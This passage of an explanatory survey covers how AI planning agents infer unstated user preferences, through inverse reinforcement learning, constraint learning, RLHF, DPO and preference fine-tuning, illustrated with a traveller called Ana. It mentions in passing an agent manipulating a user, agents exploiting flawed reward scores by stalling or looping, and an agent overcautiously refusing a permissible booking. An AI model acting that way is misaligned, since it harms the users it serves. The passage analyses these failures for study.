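Economists often settle the matter by assumption instead. Choice probabilities determine only the differences between the values of actions:

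log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

With five actions in a state, this gives four numbers for five unknown rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a common remedy: pick an "anchor" action in each state and assume that its reward is known. In the study of serialised fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero. For Ana, the anchor could be closing the app without booking. However, closing the app may be worth more when she is late for a meeting than when she is bored on a train. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards still fit her behaviour perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data, and predictions about new situations may fail.

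Another option is to assume a reward function with few unknowns, such as the crude one with only price and early departure. Rawat and Rust also point out that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits. An agent can rely on those predictions without knowing which function is right.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

The results so far take for granted how Ana turns her wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

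1. A person's policy is the product of a reward function R and a planner *p*, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's good reasoning and all their biases.
2. Observation can reveal at most π. Armstrong and Mindermann let the agent know π perfectly, so further observation cannot help.
3. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: let *p* be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
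4. An agent might choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
5. Any such program also yields π with a short addition, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a programmer can build several absurd pairs from π with a few extra lines, so these are about as simple as a pair can be.
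6. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It also has a mirror image, with the planner and the reward function both reversed, that is about as complex as the original. Simplicity therefore cannot pick out the reasonable pair.

In one absurd pair, Ana wants nothing and books late flights by reflex. In another, she values only doing exactly what she does. In the mirror image of the reasonable pair, she loves dawn flights and plans carefully to avoid what she loves. All of these pairs predict the same bookings in every environment, so watching her in new situations can't distinguish them. They matter because an agent that accepted the mirror image would put her on the 6:00 flight. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, without further assumptions, whatever an agent does, its loss will be at least half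 the worst possible loss under some reward function.

The steps about simplicity are the weakest, because program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the reasonable pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and describe these results as semi-formal. They argue that the results hold in any reasonable language, although nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

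They conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about people, which it cannot deduce from behaviour. Humans evidently have some, because they judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it. Designers can supply an agent with such assumptions. One is Boltzmann-rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often. This rules out the mirror-image Ana, but it leads to errors when a person systematically departs from it.

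### Mistaking a habit for a preference

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) measured such an error with a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. The driver picks up a passenger at one landmark and delivers them to another. The driver loses a point for each move, except that entering any of up to five cells carries no penalty, perhaps because the driver enjoys those streets. The agent must infer which cells these are. The driver strings together familiar routes instead of weighing each move separately, for example by driving to work and then to the landmark next door, even where a direct route would be better.

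After five trips, standard Bayesian IRL gave the true reward function a probability below 0.03. A version that allowed for familiar routes gave it 0.55, without being given those routes in advance. In a related test, the standard method gave the true reward function a lower probability as the number of trips grew, because the driver repeated the same detours.

Cundy and Filan also tested the agent on real people, who were trying to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The agent had to use each player's early clicks to choose between the real target and another page at the same distance. Allowing for familiar routes improved its accuracy from 62% to 66%, a much smaller gain than in the simulation.

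If Ana only ever opens one airline's app, she may pay €250 for a 10:00 flight without seeing the €150 dawn flight on another site. An agent that assumes she saw both would raise the probability that she dislikes early starts from 0.50 to 0.81, but the probability should stay at 0.50 because she never saw the dawn flight.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the agent's model of the person is wrong. Their later *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a slightly wrong model can produce a very wrong reward function. For example, an agent can be wrong about how much a person discounts the future. Suppose Ana will pay at most €60 today to avoid a dawn flight ten weeks from now, and discounts future comfort by 5% a week. Ten weeks of discounting multiply its value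 by 0.60, so avoiding the flight is worth €100 to her on the day. An agent that assumes she doesn't discount sets *w* at €60, and would put her on a dawn flight tomorrow to save €80.

Researchers have tried to correct for particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and inconsistent discounting. Others learn the planner itself, either from examples or by assuming that people are nearly Boltzmann-rational. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it extremely difficult to carry out and object that it assumes human goals match those of evolution.

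Each of these methods adds an assumption about the person, as Armstrong and Mindermann say any method must. If a method considers only a limited set of planners, the data can favour one over another, as they did with the taxi driver, but they cannot reveal a bias that none of those planners has. A booking agent is more likely to mistake Ana's habit for a preference, or her not knowing about an option for not wanting it, than to conclude that she secretly loves dawn flights. Ana can correct the second mistake by saying that she never saw the cheaper flight, but the agent then has to assume that she remembers correctly and means what she says.

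### A dislike or a prohibition?

If Ana dislikes early flights enough to pay up to €100 to avoid one, she will usually take a dawn flight that saves her €150. If she avoids them because she has to look after her children until 8:00, she will turn that flight down however much it saves. Her earlier choices may fit both explanations, because most of the dawn flights she turned down would have saved her very little.

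The Boltzmann model from the earlier examples (α = 1, *w* = €100) indicates how much the agent can learn from each refusal. Under the prohibition, Ana always refuses.

| Saving that Ana turns down | Probability that she refuses if she only dislikes early flights | Probability of a prohibition afterwards, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| €50 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| €150 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
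| €300 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Ten refusals of a €10 saving raise the probability of a prohibition to 0.82, about as much as one refusal of a €150 saving. A single dawn flight in her record is strong evidence against a prohibition, unless somebody else had the children that day. If she disliked dawn flights enough to pay €5,000 to avoid one, she would make the same choices as she would under a prohibition at any fare she is likely to see. The difference matters when the dawn flight is the only one left. If she just strongly dislikes it, she will grumble and take it, but if she has the children at home, she needs to know early enough to find a babysitter or move the meeting.

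An agent can deliberately look for the informative cases. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, have a robot choose the start and end points of each demonstration so that the demonstrator's path is likely to touch the part of the constraint the robot is least sure about. In simulation and on a robot arm, this recovered constraints more accurately than choosing the points at random. Ana's agent could ask whether she would take a 6:00 flight to save €300.

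### Inferring what someone avoids

Inverse constraint learning looks for prohibitions. It takes the reward function as known and searches for a constraint that explains why the person did not earn more reward. The algorithm starts with no constraint and finds the policy with the highest reward. It then compares the states this policy visits with the states in the demonstrations, and forbids those that only the policy visits. It finds the best policy under the new constraint and repeats the comparison. If Ana's known reward is a low price, the first policy books the dawn flight because it is the cheapest. Ana never books that flight, so the algorithm forbids dawn departures.

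The method therefore treats an ordinary dislike as a prohibition whenever the known reward function omits it. Yang and Sibai (2025) acknowledge a version of this problem in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, where the algorithm learns to forbid safe states if the expert departs from the assumed behaviour in places that are safe. They describe the result as conservative, which is often acceptable for a robot near a cliff, but Ana could miss the meeting because the agent refused to book the only flight left.

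Even with the right reward function, the algorithm does not recover the constraint the person has in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who must not hit a tree. The failure states are those in which the car has hit it. A larger set also includes the states from which a crash is unavoidable because the car is too close and too fast to stop. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube. To avoid the tree, a driver must stay out of the whole tube, and staying out of it is enough. The best policies are therefore the same whether the constraint is the failure states or the tube, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two. Qadri and colleagues prove that an exact version of the algorithm recovers the tube.

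The tube depends on the car's brakes as well as the tree. If a car with weaker brakes reuses the learned constraint, it may be unable to stop in time from a state that the constraint allows. A car with better brakes would keep further from the tree than it has to.

Ana's actual constraint is that she cannot leave home before 8:00, because her children would be alone. Suppose she needs two hours to get from her door to the gate. If she booked a 9:00 flight, she would have to either leave the children alone or miss the flight. Her record contains no flights before 10:00, so the agent learns to forbid them. A second agent that reuses this rule for trains would reject an 8:30 departure from a station ten minutes away, which she could catch. If she moves further from the airport, the rule will permit flights that she can no longer reach. The agent should store the reason for the rule if it can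 find out. Otherwise, it should relearn the rule when her circumstances change.

Some constraints concern the order of events, such as not paying for the hotel until the flight is confirmed. A list of forbidden states cannot express these constraints unless each state records what has already happened. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns them as formulas in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines formulas to find one that accepts every demonstration and rejects the trajectories of earlier policies. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy that obeys the new formula, and the two steps alternate.

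In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay at least 0.2 away from red regions at all times, and at least 0.25 away from blue ones until coming within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, ILCL learned an almost equivalent rule with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Trajectories that obeyed the learned rule broke the true rule 1.3% of the time. When the true rule was about visiting three regions in order, trajectories that obeyed the learned rule broke it 18.5% of the time.

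Transfer to new environments was less reliable. When the robot had to insert a peg into a hole at unfamiliar angles, its policy broke the true constraint in 63.3% of runs. Most of these violations were slight, and a run counted even if the robot broke the constraint only for a moment. Across all the tasks, all but one of the violation rates for competing methods were above 85%. Cho and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the policy is trained, which can allow small violations in exchange for reward, so a correct formula does not guarantee that the agent will obey it.

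Many methods for learning constraints also need examples of unsafe behaviour, which are hard to collect. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a system that generates them in simulation instead. The system learns from safe demonstrations how the environment responds to actions, then slightly alters the demonstrated actions and keeps the alternatives that would have earned more reward. If the expert did as well as the constraint allows, these alternatives must break it.

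In four simulated mazes, the system inferred a forbidden region whose overlap with the real one averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Two existing methods scored 0.43 and 0.38, although they also had data that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, the system's policies broke the constraint 35 to 97% less often than those of the main competing method.

The reasoning assumes that the experts act optimally and that the reward function includes everything they care about. Zhang and colleagues list their assumption that the reward is known as a limitation. It is reasonable for a robot whose task is to run forwards. But if Ana passes up a cheaper dawn flight that would have earned more reward, the method would conclude that she is not allowed to take it. To distinguish what Ana dislikes from what she is not allowed to do, an agent still needs to ask her or see her refuse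 a large saving.

### Choices that express no settled preference

A user may have no reward function to recover. No single ranking of the bets explains both the choices Slovic's casino gamblers made and the prices they gave. If Ana's preferences are like theirs, *w* has no true value for an agent to find in her behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) also argues that preferences leave out much of the content of the values behind them, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. Ana, for example, may have no rate at which she would trade money for breakfast with her children.

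An agent can manage without one exact value. Suppose Ana says she would pay €40 to avoid a 6:00 start, but when choosing between two real flights, she takes the later one until the difference reaches about €90. Her answer and her choices both favour the later flight when it costs less than €40 extra and the 6:00 flight when the difference is more than €90, so the agent can act on its own in those cases. In between, it can show her both flights and let her choose, without treating either number as the real one. This works best for decisions she makes often, since repetition and feedback reduced preference reversals in later market experiments. It does not help much with a once-in-a-lifetime trip.

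The objection applies less to her childcare, because she knows whether anyone else can look after the children at 6:00, though she may not know how much she values an hour of sleep.

Manipulation is also harder to detect when a person forms a preference while using the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates a person when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. That test needs a reward function that exists before the agent intervenes. If Ana forms her preference while looking at the agent's list of flights, there is no earlier preference to compare it with. The agent can at least vary the order of the list and how it presents prices, and check whether her choices change.

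## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback teach an agent which plans people prefer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on people's judgements of its plans. People compare two plans and pick the better one, and training then makes the agent more likely to produce plans like those they picked. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of something the user did, whereas RLHF needs only a judgement, and people can often judge a plan that they could not have made. Ana may not know how to plan three weeks in Japan, but she can tell which of two itineraries she prefers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks of this kind, where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it.

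### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. From there, the work has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two plans for the same request, and a person picks the better one.
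2. Fit a reward model. Developers train a neural network to give each plan a number, so that the numbers predict which plan people pick.
3. Optimise the policy. The language model writes new plans, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring plans more likely.

OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The reward model replaces human judges in this last step because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people could practically provide.

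To fit the reward model, developers usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a request *x*, it gives the probability that a person prefers plan ξ₁ to plan ξ₂ as

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ | x) = σ(r(x, ξ₁) − r(x, ξ₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with α = 1. It predicts that people choose each plan half the time if the two rewards are equal. If the rewards differ by 1, people should choose the plan with the higher reward 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

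Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, ξ_w) − r(x, ξ_l))

over all the comparisons, where ξ_w is the plan that won and ξ_l the one that lost. A reward model that scores the winner 1 higher than the loser has a loss of 0.31 on that comparison, and one that scores it 1 lower has a loss of 1.31. If 73 out of 100 people prefer a mid-morning itinerary to a dawn one, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1.

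The comparisons determine only this difference, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the amount added can even differ between requests, because people only compare plans for the same request. If a trip to Lisbon scores 5 and a plan to tidy the kitchen scores 3, the trip isn't necessarily the better plan, and neither plan is necessarily good. The agent also can't tell from the scores whether Ana would rather stay at home than take the best trip it found.

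In the last step, the developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, ξ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the language model before this step, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(ξ | x) / π₀(ξ | x)) over the plans that π generates. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away from π₀. The number β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

Suppose π₀ picks a dawn flight 80% of the time and a mid-morning flight 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the mid-morning flight one point higher. The best policy picks the mid-morning flight 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. Developers use the penalty even though it makes the agent pick the better flight less often, because the reward model is accurate only for plans similar to those people compared. A policy that moves too far from π₀ can find plans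 that score well but that nobody would want. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and said which was better, or that the two were equally good or could not be compared. The reward model learned from these answers while the agent kept practising and people kept comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people occasionally get even obvious choices wrong.

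On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agents to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison and between half an hour and five hours on each task. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 comparisons and in less than an hour.

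Training did not penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy, which behaved at random anyway. New comparisons during training kept the reward model accurate as the agent's behaviour changed. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

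"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people's comparisons were more consistent. On its robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict scores.

### Fitting the policy without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy can be trained directly on comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from the objective above in four steps.

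1. The policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula: π*(ξ | x) = π₀(ξ | x) · exp(r(x, ξ) / β) / Z(x). This is where the percentages for the two flights came from. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1, and is too expensive to compute for a language model because it adds up every plan the model could write.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, ξ) = β log(π*(ξ | x) / π₀(ξ | x)) + β log Z(x).
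3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so β log Z(x) cancels.
4. The probability of each human choice now depends only on the policy. Developers can therefore adjust the policy itself to make those choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

−log σ( β log(π(ξ_w | x) / π₀(ξ_w | x)) − β log(π(ξ_l | x) / π₀(ξ_l | x)) )

The two flights can serve as a check. With β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of the mid-morning flight from 20% to 40.5% and lowered that of the dawn flight from 80% to 59.5%. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.70 and −0.30. They differ by 1, the reward difference the example started with.

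Each training step in direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the plan people preferred and lowers that of the one they rejected. The change is largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could break down without this weighting. They tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters on controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue, none of which involved planning, and it did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning.

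DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons between an earlier model's plans. The Pong experiment used a separate reward model, but it suggests that a policy trained on fixed comparisons may reach situations that none of them covered.

### What developers use now

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert divides this process into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. Companies have not published the full training methods for the leading models, but those models go through many rounds of training. Several recent ones, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, were made by training separate specialist models and then training a single model to imitate them all.

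Developers still use both DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning so that an existing reward model scores plans the current policy has just written. That stage takes its prompts from a public dataset of human preferences but uses only the reward model's scores, not the human choices in the dataset.

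Another common tool is the rubric, which splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model judges the criteria one by one, and a formula combines the results into a single reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses programs where they can check the answer, a rubric for research reports, and elsewhere a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response.

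A planning agent's training can be divided the same way. A program can check that Ana's flight costs at most €300 and lands before the meeting, but judging whether she would enjoy the trip requires a reward model, a rubric or Ana herself.

### What people judge when they compare parts of a plan

Christiano and colleagues' clips began and ended in the middle of a task. To learn from such clips, they assumed that people add up the rewards within each one:

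P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = σ(Σ r(ξ₁) − Σ r(ξ₂))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and where it leads. They propose that people compare regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret(ξ) = V*(start) − [Σ r(ξ) + V*(end)]

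where V*(s) is the total reward that a perfect agent would still earn from state *s*. The probability of preferring ξ₁ is then σ(regret(ξ₂) − regret(ξ₁)).

Suppose Ana watches two recordings of an agent using a travel site. Each click gives the agent a reward of −1, and both recordings start four clicks away from a finished booking. In the first, the agent makes two useful clicks. In the second, it clicks two pages into the car hire section and will have to go back.

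| | Useful clicks | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks needed at the start | 4 | 4 |
| Clicks in the recording | 2 | 2 |
| Clicks still needed at the end | 2 | 6 |
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The summed-reward account predicts that Ana is indifferent, while the regret account predicts a 98% probability that she prefers the useful clicks. Knox and colleagues illustrate the point with the same numbers in a grid where one agent walks towards its goal and another walks away from it.

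In another example, the summed-reward account ranks the wrong clip higher. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while in the other, a car scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the first clip has the higher sum.

The accounts also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a direct flight is worth 0 to Ana, and a ticket with a tight connection is worth −10 if she misses it, which happens half the time. If making the connection is worth 9, she should take the direct flight, and if it is worth 11, she should take the risk. Someone who compares outcomes without error ranks the made connection first, the direct flight second and the missed connection last in both cases, so these rankings aren't enough to tell which ticket she should buy. Someone who compares decisions prefers the direct flight in the first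 case and the risky ticket in the second, even when Ana misses the connection. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this second kind are always enough to identify the best policies.

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the rules of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Fifty of the workers then gave a total of 1,812 preferences between short clips of the game. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret account, 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing, which means they gave the workers' actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret fits better, but both accounts leave most of the variation unexplained. With enough of these preferences, both led to nearly optimal policies, but the regret account needed fewer.

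### When a learned score is mistaken for a reward

Most RLHF software assumes summed rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), the question is what such software learns if people really judge by regret. The answer is the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. An agent with these scores needs no further planning, since it can take the highest-scoring action at each step. If it treats the scores as rewards and plans with them anyway, it reaches the same policy with more work, because the scores are the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term.

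Comparisons between clips of equal length determine only the differences between actions' scores, so the best action may wrongly score slightly above or below zero. If refreshing the search results scores +0.1 instead of 0, an agent that adds up its scores gets the highest total by refreshing forever and never booking. If every action has a slightly negative score, the agent tries to finish as soon as it can, even if Ana asked it to keep watching for a cheaper fare.

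Knox and colleagues used the sign of such loops to predict when planning with the scores would do better or worse than taking the highest-scoring action. The two approaches differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of those. The error is therefore often harmless. It becomes less likely if the training clips continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for every later step, because this gives the scores a fixed reference point.

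Developers can also avoid much of the problem by showing people complete plans. If two plans start from the same state, run to the end and have predictable results, the summed-reward and regret accounts predict the same preference. Two finished itineraries for the same request nearly meet these conditions, although delays and missed connections make their results less predictable.

A conversation with a planning agent can take several turns, so a rater who sees only one message may have to judge an unfinished plan, such as when the agent asks Ana whether she has a suitcase. Early RLHF systems such as ChatGPT treated each reply as a complete task and ignored its effect on later turns. Knox and colleagues consider this hard to justify if raters judge a reply by the sum of its rewards. It makes sense if they judge by regret, meaning how far the reply falls short of the best choice, because their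 preference then already includes what the reply makes possible later. Even then, the rater has to foresee that asking about the suitcase will lead to a better booking.

### Choosing which plans to compare

A comparison has two possible answers, so it can supply at most one bit of information. To tell 1,000 candidate reward functions apart, an agent needs at least ten comparisons, even if the user never makes a mistake. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that a demonstration reveals an action at every step, while a comparison reveals only which trajectory won. He therefore has the robot choose the comparison whose answer it expects to be most informative. For a question *q*, the expected information is

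H(answer | q) − E[H(answer | q, r)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the agent is about the answer. The second is how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew the user's reward function.

The two hypotheses about Ana from the Lisbon example show how this works. Either she doesn't care about early starts or she would pay €100 to avoid one, and the agent begins with even odds. It can offer her a dawn flight and a later one, and choose the price difference:

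| Question | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Later flight costs €10 more | 0.14 bits |
| Later flight costs €50 more | 0.16 bits |
| Later flight costs €100 more | 0.13 bits |
| Later flight costs €300 more | 0.005 bits |
| Two mid-morning flights at the same price | 0 bits |

At €300, Ana would almost certainly take the dawn flight under either hypothesis, so the agent would learn little from her answer about which hypothesis is true. Asking her to choose between the two mid-morning flights would be useless too, because she would be equally likely to pick either one under both hypotheses. An agent that always asked the question whose answer it was least sure of could waste her time on pairs like this.

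If the agent keeps asking questions like the €50 one until it is 95% sure either way, it needs about six answers on average, assuming the answers are independent. The best question depends on the hypotheses being compared. Asking about a €300 saving is nearly useless here, although it was the most informative question for telling a dislike from a prohibition.

Christiano and colleagues used a rough method to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. They trained several reward models on different samples of the data and picked the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Bıyık lets people give richer answers, such as picking the best of several trajectories, ranking them, or indicating how strongly they prefer one. He demonstrated his methods on simulated driving, home robots and leg exoskeletons.

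### From the average person to one user

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons learns how people choose on average. If 73% of comparisons favour the later flight, every traveller may slightly prefer it, or 73% of travellers may insist on it while the rest never take it. The model learns the same reward difference, 1, in both cases. Suppose half of all travellers would pay €100 to avoid a dawn start and the other half would pay nothing. A single reward model estimates that avoiding it is worth about €50 to everyone. If the later flight costs €70 more, the agent books everyone on the dawn flight, including the half who would have paid the extra.

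A user-specific reward model r(x, ξ, z) has an additional input *z*, a short list of numbers that describes the user. Nobody tells the agent what *z* is. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, build on a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues, variational preference learning, which infers it with two neural networks. One reads a set of comparisons by the same user and estimates *z*. The other takes *z* and a trajectory and predicts the reward. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

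E[Σ log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when *z* predicts the user's choices well. The second keeps the estimate *q* close to a general distribution *p*(*z*), so that a few answers don't change the estimate too much.

A simpler design gives all users the same set of reward components, or bases, and gives each user their own weights:

r_u(ξ) = w_u1 · b₁(ξ) + w_u2 · b₂(ξ) + … + w_uK · b_K(ξ)

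Everyone's comparisons together determine the components *b*, so Ana's own comparisons only have to determine her *K* weights, which can save her many questions. If twelve separate preferences matter to travellers and each takes about six answers to settle, as the dawn flight did, Ana would have to answer about seventy questions. But preferences often go together. Somebody who pays to avoid dawn flights may also pay for direct ones and for hotels near the station. If two components describe most travellers well, and each of Ana's two weights also takes about six answers to settle, she would only have to answer about a dozen questions.

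The saving depends on Ana resembling other users. If few of them have to stay home with children until 8:00, as she does, none of the components will represent that constraint, and no choice of weights will describe her preferences correctly.

### What everybody's comparisons have in common

Lin and Brown use comparisons from many people for the opposite purpose, to find what those people agree on. They assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part:

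r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

The shared part of the reward is −*K* for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. Here *K* is the size of the penalty, not a number of components. If a trajectory has *L* steps and *K* is more than 2*L* times the largest personal reward, no personal preference can outweigh a single unsafe step, so everyone ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from all these people also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

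A developer can add this reward model to the reward for a new task, but the model has also learned what most of the people wanted in their own tasks. In one test, a majority who preferred a low speed supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, and the reward model overvalued low speeds as well as safety. If the new task requires going fast, the two rewards conflict, and the result depends heavily on how the developer weights them.

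Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of rewards. They use variational preference learning to train a set of skills, each matching what one kind of user prefers. A second policy then learns to switch between these skills to earn as much reward as possible on a new task. Because every kind of user avoids unsafe actions, every skill does too, so the agent stays mostly safe without a safety reward.

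The experiments tested two versions on six simulated control tasks. Safety cost is measured relative to that of an agent that pursues only the task reward, and task reward relative to that of a method with access to the true safety reward.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
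| Combined skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |

When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, average scores fell by less than 0.02 for the combined skills and by at least 0.1 for the weighted sum. In a language test with one query and two simulated users, the combined skills reduced the safety cost from 0.24 to zero, but the task reward also fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

Lin and Brown generated all the comparisons from reward functions they had written, so the simulated users shared one safety rule and applied it consistently. When they flipped some of the answers at random, the agents became less safe. Real users may also agree less than they seem to. A booking agent could reasonably learn from all its users never to enter card details on an unfamiliar site, and apply that to Ana from her first request. But if most of the comparisons came from parents of young children,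 it might also learn not to book anyone a flight before 8:00.

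## How are language-model planners fine-tuned to act on unstated preferences?

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights by training it further on examples of a particular task. For a planning agent, an example is usually a whole trajectory written as text: the request, the user's past behaviour, the agent's reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the finished plan.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good trajectories and train the model to reproduce them. Training minimises

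−Σ log π(yₜ | u, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where *u* is everything the agent has been given and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens, or pieces of text, that it should write. The alternative is reinforcement learning on the scores of the model's own plans, as in the last step of RLHF.

Suppose the training example for Ana's request ends with a 10:00 flight, but a 10:30 flight at the same price would suit her just as well. Supervised fine-tuning on that example makes the model more likely to choose the 10:00 flight and less likely to give any other answer, including the 10:30 flight. Training on scores can avoid this by giving both flights the same score. However, scores help only if the model sometimes writes a good plan on its own, while the model can learn from examples of plans it would never have found.

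### A planner trained on records of behaviour

*Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on travel planning. Its dataset has 11,400 tasks, 9,000 of them for training. Each task pairs a short request, such as a three-day trip to Beijing, with a record of about 40 of the user's past clicks, favourites and bookings. The agent has to work out from the record what kind of hotel or food the user likes.

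Cheng and colleagues took 14 preference attributes, such as hotel class, cuisine and how far someone is willing to walk, from the logs of a large Chinese travel platform and combined them into user profiles. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated each user and chose from a database of 80,600 real hotels, restaurants and other places. Easy tasks involve one preference and about 14 past actions, and hard tasks involve about four preferences and 67 actions.

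A plan has to satisfy up to 32 constraints, ten of which concern the user's preferences. The other 22 are rules that apply to every plan, such as visiting places only when they are open, arranging three meals a day and leaving no gap of more than two hours between 9:00 and 21:00. A plan with a free afternoon would break that last rule, even if the traveller wanted the time free.

B2T-Agent has nine tools, including searches for hotels, restaurants and trains. It can also write notes to a memory and read them later. In one example, the user's record is full of Hunan restaurants and five-star hotels. The agent notes that the user likes spicy food and five-star hotels, runs several searches at once, saves the plan for the first day, and reads its notes again before writing the full itinerary. Given the same request, an untrained agent searches for one thing at a time, loses track of the preferences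 and runs out of turns.

Cheng and colleagues scored each attempt with

R = P + F · (C + U)

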